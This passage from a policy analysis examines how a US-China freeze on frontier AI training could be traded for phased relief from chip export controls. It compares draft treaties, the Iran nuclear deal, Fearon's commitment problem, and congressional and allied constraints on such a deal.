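Belfield argues that the threat of losing access would work because chips go out of date so quickly that countries have to keep buying them. That is true in a race, but a freeze would weaken the threat, since a country that isn't training frontier models can manage with old chips for longer. The agreement needs only a few supplier countries to start, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main bottlenecks.

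That makes the agreement easier to start and harder for China to accept. Belfield acknowledges that critics may see it as unfairly dividing countries into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. He answers that the present controls simply cut China off, while his agreement would offer it a way back. This defence is fair, and the offer would help with the gap in computing capacity if China really could qualify.

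But Belfield expects the agency to begin without China, because of general hostility between Washington and Beijing, China's objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. China would then have to join a system whose rules its rivals had written. The agreement is also not a freeze, and the same paper explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models themselves. If both proposals went ahead, China could comply with the treaty, get its chips and still fall further behind in models.

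This design could be used for a freeze only if the suppliers accepted the same training limit as their customers and China had a vote on the standards. Otherwise, it would formalize the lock-in.

### A draft treaty that gathers chips into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues would give China much more power. Their draft agreement makes the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that can act only if all its members agree. A technical body under the council would track chips and check how countries used them, and either government could veto that body's decisions.

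Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so smaller groups pose little danger. Large data centres could stay where they are and private owners could keep their chips, but many smaller groups would have to move into larger sites. Each government would update a list of its chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. If inspectors couldn't tell whether a site was obeying the rules, its chips would have to be switched off.

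The deadline looks unrealistic even by the draft's own estimates. Under the timeline in an appendix, monitoring would begin on the first day at the largest sites and by day 100 for groups above 100 chips, while the smallest groups would have two years. But most chips are in large sites, so those that missed the deadline would be a small share of the total.

The draft would ease controls for countries that join. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales to outsiders would normally be refused. Every sale of chipmaking tools, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval. A country could join, use imported tools to build up its factories and then leave, whereas imported chips would last only a few years. The council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year.

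This removes much of the lock-in complaint. Both countries would face the same low training limit, which would erode the American lead in models, and China could buy chips to narrow the gap in capacity. But the rule on tools brings part of the complaint back. Washington could veto a Dutch machine for a factory in Shanghai, and Beijing could do the same for a factory in Arizona, but a standstill would favor the side that already has the better factories. China would get easy access to finished chips, which it has often turned away, but no assured access to the tools it seems to want most.

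Equal vetoes also weaken enforcement. If American intelligence found a suspected secret data centre in China, a surprise inspection would need the council's unanimous consent, so China could block it. The United States could likewise block an inspection of an American site. Each government could still use satellites and other intelligence, and a refusal would look suspicious, but these are poor substitutes for an inspection.

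Relief can't be recalled, so the draft tries to deter countries from leaving by requiring them to give 12 months' notice, then hand over or disable their monitored chips and advanced chipmaking equipment. But a government that wanted to break the freeze would be the least likely to comply. The draft allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military action against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, but threats to bomb data centres are hard to believe when both countries have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips. That threat might be more credible if engineers could make the switches secure.

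### What the Iran nuclear deal did

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal is a useful precedent for phased relief because it went through every stage, including collapse. It began with a smaller interim agreement in November 2013, under which Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent and got back $4.2 billion of its frozen money in instalments over six months, along with some other relief.

The full deal followed in July 2015 between Iran and six powers, including the United States and China. Iran had to act first. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, shipped roughly 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed these steps on 16 January 2016, and the United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day. By American estimates, Iran would then have needed about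 a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal.

The snapback clause reversed the usual effect of a veto in the United Nations Security Council. If a participant complained of serious violations, the UN sanctions on Iran would return automatically unless the council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent the sanctions' return.

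Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. The United States reimposed sanctions that August and November. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. When the United States tried to use the snapback clause in 2020, most of the Security Council refused to recognise the attempt because it had left the deal.

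Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause on 28 August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. The UN sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China called this invalid. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and years of experience with better centrifuges, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June. The clause worked as written, but restoring the sanctions could not undo any of this.

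A chip deal could follow the same order, with a small trial first, then a verified action by China, and then relief. It could also improve on the snapback by having chip licences expire every 90 days unless inspectors reported compliance, so the controls would return without a vote. But the comparison with Iran fails in several ways.

China could reverse a freeze more quickly than Iran could undo its early steps under the nuclear deal, because China would only have to stop training and could restart the same day. Iran's relief was also mainly money and oil sales, which didn't enrich uranium, so its breakout time grew even as the relief arrived. Chips would shorten China's breakout time, the time it would need to train a model beyond the freeze's limits after quitting the deal. That is a reason to release them in much smaller amounts, or to keep them where Washington could still control them.

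The Iran deal limited one country's programme, whereas a freeze would bind both the United States and China. Chinese inspectors would have to enter American data centres, and Beijing would want its own snapback for American violations. Unlike Iran, which had no comparable leverage over Washington, China could have its export restrictions on gallium or rare earths return automatically if American companies resumed frontier training.

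### An illustrative staged trade

In the following trade, Washington would first grant relief it could easily withdraw and leave the most permanent relief until last. The quantities and dates are invented.

| Step | What both countries do | American relief | What Washington could lose | What Beijing could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Months 1 to 6 | Declare all data centres larger than 10,000 H100s and report large training runs in advance | Rental of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in US-run data centres, only for running models | A few months of extra Chinese AI use | Some secrecy about its data centres |
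| 2. Months 7 to 18 | Stop frontier training and admit each other's inspectors | 500,000 H20-class chips for inspected sites, in quarterly batches | The delivered chips and a year of progress | A year of progress, and its place in the race if America breaks out first |
| 3. Months 19 to 36 | Limit the links between chips and allow inspections at short notice | 500,000 H200s and a million stacks of HBM, in batches | More chips, and memory inside Chinese processors | Sales for Huawei, and secrecy about its factories |
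| 4. From year 4 | Agree on limits to chip production | Guaranteed servicing of tools in China, then selected new ones | Control over part of China's future chip supply | The freedom to expand its factories without limit |

At each step, the US would ease controls only after inspectors or intelligence agencies had confirmed the actions required for that step. The declarations in the first step could go through the AI channel that Trump and Xi set up in September. Beijing would give up less by making them than it might seem, because intelligence agencies can probably already find data centres of that size, according to Scher and colleagues.

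These figures assume that China starts with 6 million H100-equivalents, the 2027 forecast excluding rented chips, and adds no other compute of its own. The first step would give it 23 per cent more compute, and American companies could cut off all of that addition in a day. If the deal failed after the second step, China would keep 500,000 H20s, equal to about 75,000 H100s for training, or 1.3 per cent of its starting compute.

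The third step would shorten China's breakout time much more than the earlier steps. The H200s would add 500,000 H100-equivalents. The memory would be enough for 125,000 Huawei processors, equal to about 73,000 H100s at the average speed of Huawei's 2026 chips. Altogether, China would keep about 650,000 additional H100-equivalents, which would increase its starting stock by 11 per cent and shorten its breakout time by about a tenth. After the fourth step, the reduction in breakout time would depend on how many chips the new tools made, and it would grow every year.

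Beijing might object that this order leaves what it wants most until last. Replacing the H20s in the second step with the million stacks of memory would partly answer that objection, and would give China about the same training power (73,000 H100-equivalents instead of 75,000). China would be able to run less AI, because 500,000 H20s have far more memory bandwidth than the 125,000 Huawei processors built with that memory. But Huawei would get the orders and the practice, and Washington would learn early whether Beijing would let inspectors count memory in its factories.

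## Whether either side could rely on the promise

In a staged trade, each government acts now in return for something the other will do later. In the illustrative trade, China would go without frontier training for two and a half years before it got the chipmaking tools it seems to want most. If Washington then withheld the tools, no court could make it hand them over.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a bargain to a fight and still fail to reach it, because they can foresee that one of them would later gain by breaking it and that nobody could force that state to comply. This can happen even when neither state is hostile or misjudges the other.

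### What each side would gain by breaking the deal

The invented scores used earlier illustrate how strong the temptation might be. If Washington badly wants a freeze and eases export controls to get one, China scores 55 and the United States 60 with a deal, and each scores 50 without one.

Once China had stopped training, Washington could hold back the relief. If China stayed in the freeze anyway, the United States would get 70 points, and if China quit, it would be back at 50. With q as the chance that China stays, Washington gains by cheating if

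70q + 50(1 − q) > 60

which means q has to be more than one half. An open refusal would probably make China quit, but a slow one might not. Nvidia told PBS News in *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) that the review and licensing of its H200 sales took more than half a year. Beijing would have trouble telling that kind of delay from bad faith, just as American officials have had trouble interpreting slow deliveries of rare earths.

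China's temptation depends on how much of the relief it could keep after leaving. The earlier example supposed that giving China the chips before any deal would raise its no-deal score from 50 to 70. If it received the same chips under the deal and then quit, it would get 70 points by leaving and 55 by staying. If it could keep only a share k of the relief, it would leave when

50 + 20k > 55

so k has to be more than one quarter. With these numbers, Washington would need to be able to take back at least three-quarters of the relief, which favours rented compute over chips and chips over tools. A threat to tighten the controls would help too. If it would cost China 15 points, as supposed earlier, China would get 55 points by leaving with everything, no more than by staying.

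Fearon notes that this sort of problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer changes the balance of power abruptly. That supports easing the controls in small steps. Doing so would let Washington stop early if China cheated, but it wouldn't prevent China from leaving the deal once it had enough chips.

The problem is especially hard when the thing being traded is a source of power. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. Chips are a milder case because they go out of date within a few years, but chipmaking tools stay useful for longer.

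Relief could also ease a commitment problem. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state can't promise not to exploit its future strength, so a declining state may prefer to fight while it still can. It attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ is its chance in the next period, and δ is how much the declining state values the next period compared with this one. c is the harm war would do to the declining state, measured as a multiple of the value of having everything in dispute for one period.

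Suppose δ is 0.9 and AI would raise America's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.8. China would then fight unless war cost it more than 22 periods' worth. If easing the controls held that chance to 0.6, a cost above 4 periods' worth would deter China. A nuclear war would cost far more than either, but sabotage of American data centres might not. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument in a similar way and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one country develops superintelligence.

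Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things nobody can divide are really commitment problems. Even if only one country can be first in AI, the United States and China could, for instance, agree to share what the leading AI systems earn, as long as each trusted the leader to pay.

### Who can grant relief, and who can cancel it

The president can grant most relief without asking Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch decide which goods need a licence, who gets one and on what conditions. Because BIS set the performance thresholds by rule, it can raise them the same way, or it can leave them alone and approve individual sales.

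BIS can ease chip controls substantially through licences alone, without a vote in Congress, as it did with the H200. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would deny applications to sell such chips to China and began to judge them case by case. By 11 May it had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report that PBS News describes. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million.

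BIS can cancel relief just as easily, by suspending or revoking a licence without notice. The 2018 Act exempts its decisions from most court review, so a lawsuit by Nvidia or a Chinese buyer would have little chance of saving a licence. A licence also doesn't oblige anyone to sell, so Beijing would be relying on an American company as well as the American government. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China even though it still had approvals.

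The United States can restore export controls faster than it can stop chips from reaching Chinese companies. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes a *New York Times* investigation of Aivres, a California company owned by the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 but left Aivres off it. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba ended up using those servers. An American negotiator who promised Congress that the controls would return if China cheated would have to explain why they would work better than they did before.

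### What Congress may write into law

Congress can take some of these decisions away from the president, and it is close to doing so. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed to attach them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Both chambers still have to pass the final text, and Trump has to sign it.

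| Bill | What it would do | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block other chip licences | Due to join the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad | Due to join the defence bill |
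| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools, with 150 days for allies to align their rules | Due to join the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control remote access directly, not only the export of the chips | Passed the House in January 2026, but not one of the three attached bills |

Congress could still drop the chip bills from this year's defence bill. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and this year's chip measures have support in both parties. The Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren lead the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. Some of the companies calling for a slowdown also support the chip bills. Anthropic backs several,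 while OpenAI has gone quiet about them, according to *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026).

The 30-day review would probably restrain a president less than it appears to. Under the House version, Congress could block a licence only by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*. The president can veto the resolution, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. The procedure is modelled on the one for arms sales, which Congress has never succeeded in using to stop a sale. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

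Even so, the review would fit badly with a freeze. If chip licences expired every 90 days, Congress might get another chance to object at each renewal. That could mean four disputes a year over chips for China, unless the law exempted renewals.

The MATCH Act matters more to the illustrative trade than the outright ban does, because the trade doesn't offer Blackwell chips. Negotiators softened the act so that a company such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, rather than being barred from servicing them at all. A promise to let servicing continue would then depend on Washington issuing permits, so Beijing would have to rely on one more American decision. The Chip Security Act would help a freeze, because inspectors could use the same tracking.

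In July, Beijing denounced the plan to include the bills in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress that takes over in January 2027. Any of the bills that hasn't become law by then will have to start again, but the new Senate would probably be more favorable to it. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, supports all three attached bills and summed up her view as "Don't send chips to China". In September she and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, held a news conference to pressure Trump over his meeting with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

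Trump can veto new restrictions, but he needs Democratic votes to pass a law guaranteeing relief from export controls. Some Democrats might like a freeze more than he does, but they would also have to accept chip sales to China, and few in either party have shown any interest in that.

### Which American official is making the promise

BIS said it issued the November rule on rented chips at the direction of Treasury and the National Security Council, which wrote the text. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS publish a rule it hadn't written. Bessent has accused Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department includes BIS, of failing to keep Nvidia chips out of China. Senators have voted to subpoena Lutnick if he misses a 17 December hearing on the subject.

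This splits the powers that a deal would need between different officials. Bessent leads the talks with China, but Commerce issues the licences. If he promised chips in return for a freeze, officials working for a rival would have to process the applications. BIS, the Commerce bureau that handles them, might also be short of staff. Bauerle Danzman (2026) says in *A Strategy of Extraction* that key people across the bureau have left or moved to other work.

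She thinks the administration has weakened the agency on purpose, because commitments made through formal rule-making are hard to trade away. That may overstate how much protection a formal process gives, since BIS suspended its own affiliates rule within about six weeks. But she identifies a real difficulty for a freeze, because Trump's freedom to offer relief quickly also lets him or his successor withdraw it.

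Chinese researchers seem to have concluded that the November rule doesn't settle American policy. Zhou Mi, the Commerce Ministry researcher, told The Straits Times that Beijing recognises that US agencies have "different practices". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the dispute over AI chips apart from the trade truce. Both remarks are consistent with an expectation that Trump will overrule his officials.

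That is a reasonable bet for the next round of trade talks but a poor one for a long freeze, because Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the illustrative trade began in early 2027, its fourth step would come in 2030, when Trump would no longer be in office to license the new chipmaking tools he had promised.

### Why the allies have to agree

Washington can lift its own restrictions on chipmaking tools, but the Dutch and Japanese governments have restrictions too. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, recalled that the first Trump administration persuaded the Netherlands to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. The Biden administration later got allies to restrict many more tools, and the Netherlands tightened its rules again in April 2025. If Washington offered Beijing a Dutch machine, the Dutch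 government would have to approve the sale.

The Dutch government might be glad to ease its own controls. Bauerle Danzman puts China's share of ASML's sales at nearly 30 per cent, and ASML has told investors to expect about 20 per cent this year. It would be harder to get the Dutch and the Japanese to restore the controls after a breach, once their companies had new Chinese orders. Washington can threaten them with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to products made with American technology, but an ally that thought the United States had caused the deal to collapse might resist.

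South Korea matters because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Easing the controls would let them sell more of it to China, so Seoul has a commercial reason to agree. But Seoul also has a recent reason to doubt American promises. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given South Korea the easiest access to American chips. After the Trump administration dropped that rule, it set conditions for chip access that include investing in American data centres, according to Bauerle Danzman.

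Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American companies design. Selling finished Nvidia chips to China would raise few new questions for Taipei. Letting Chinese designers use Taiwanese factories would raise more, and Taipei might refuse even if Washington asked. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list in June 2025, and opening its factories to Chinese designers would strengthen a government that claims the island as its territory.

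### What would make relief more dependable

A statute would bind later presidents better than a licence would. Congress could direct BIS to approve specified chips for as long as inspectors certified that China was keeping to the freeze. A new president couldn't repeal the statute alone, and the controls could still return after a breach because inspectors would stop certifying compliance.

Writing the permission into law would require Congress to predict which chips will matter. If Nvidia's chips kept doubling in speed every 1.43 years, the newest would be more than four times as fast after three years, and a permission limited to today's H200 would have lost much of its value. Washington would also find it hard to cut off supplies if a danger arose that the law hadn't foreseen. In any case, the current bills would write restrictions into law rather than relief from them.

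A treaty might bind the United States less than a statute would, because presidents have left treaties without asking Congress, as Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. It would also need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Its main advantage over a statute is that China would be making a formal promise too. But it would be slow to amend, which is a serious fault in an agreement about AI.

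Including allies in the agreement would make it harder for any one government to cancel the relief. China could order Dutch tools with more confidence if the Netherlands had also signed, particularly if the Dutch wanted the business. But including allies would also slow the US response to a violation. The United States imposed the November rule in three days, while the MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to change their own rules.

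If Washington eases export controls early, Beijing doesn't have to trust it to do so later, but China also has the most to gain by leaving the deal. Early relief therefore makes sense only if Washington can take it back, or if it is too small to matter much if China breaks the freeze.

The most dependable American promise so far has been the suspension of the affiliates rule. Washington has kept it in place for more than a year without a statute or a treaty, most likely because China could stop exporting minerals if the rule returned. The suspension was also in writing, unlike whatever Trump and Xi may have agreed about new chip controls. A freeze agreement could work the same way, with a text that ties Chinese mineral exports to American chip licences. Each government would give up the freedom to use its exports as leverage in other disputes, such as one over tariffs or Taiwan.

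That would discourage only Washington from cheating. To keep China in the freeze, the United States would need to have something China still wanted. In his testimony, Chhabra predicted that any exchange of American technology for Chinese minerals would last only until China could make the technology itself. He works for a company that favours strict controls, but his point follows from Fearon's logic. Selling China advanced chipmaking tools, the relief Beijing seems to want most, would help it reach that point sooner and so do the most to weaken its reasons for staying in the freeze.
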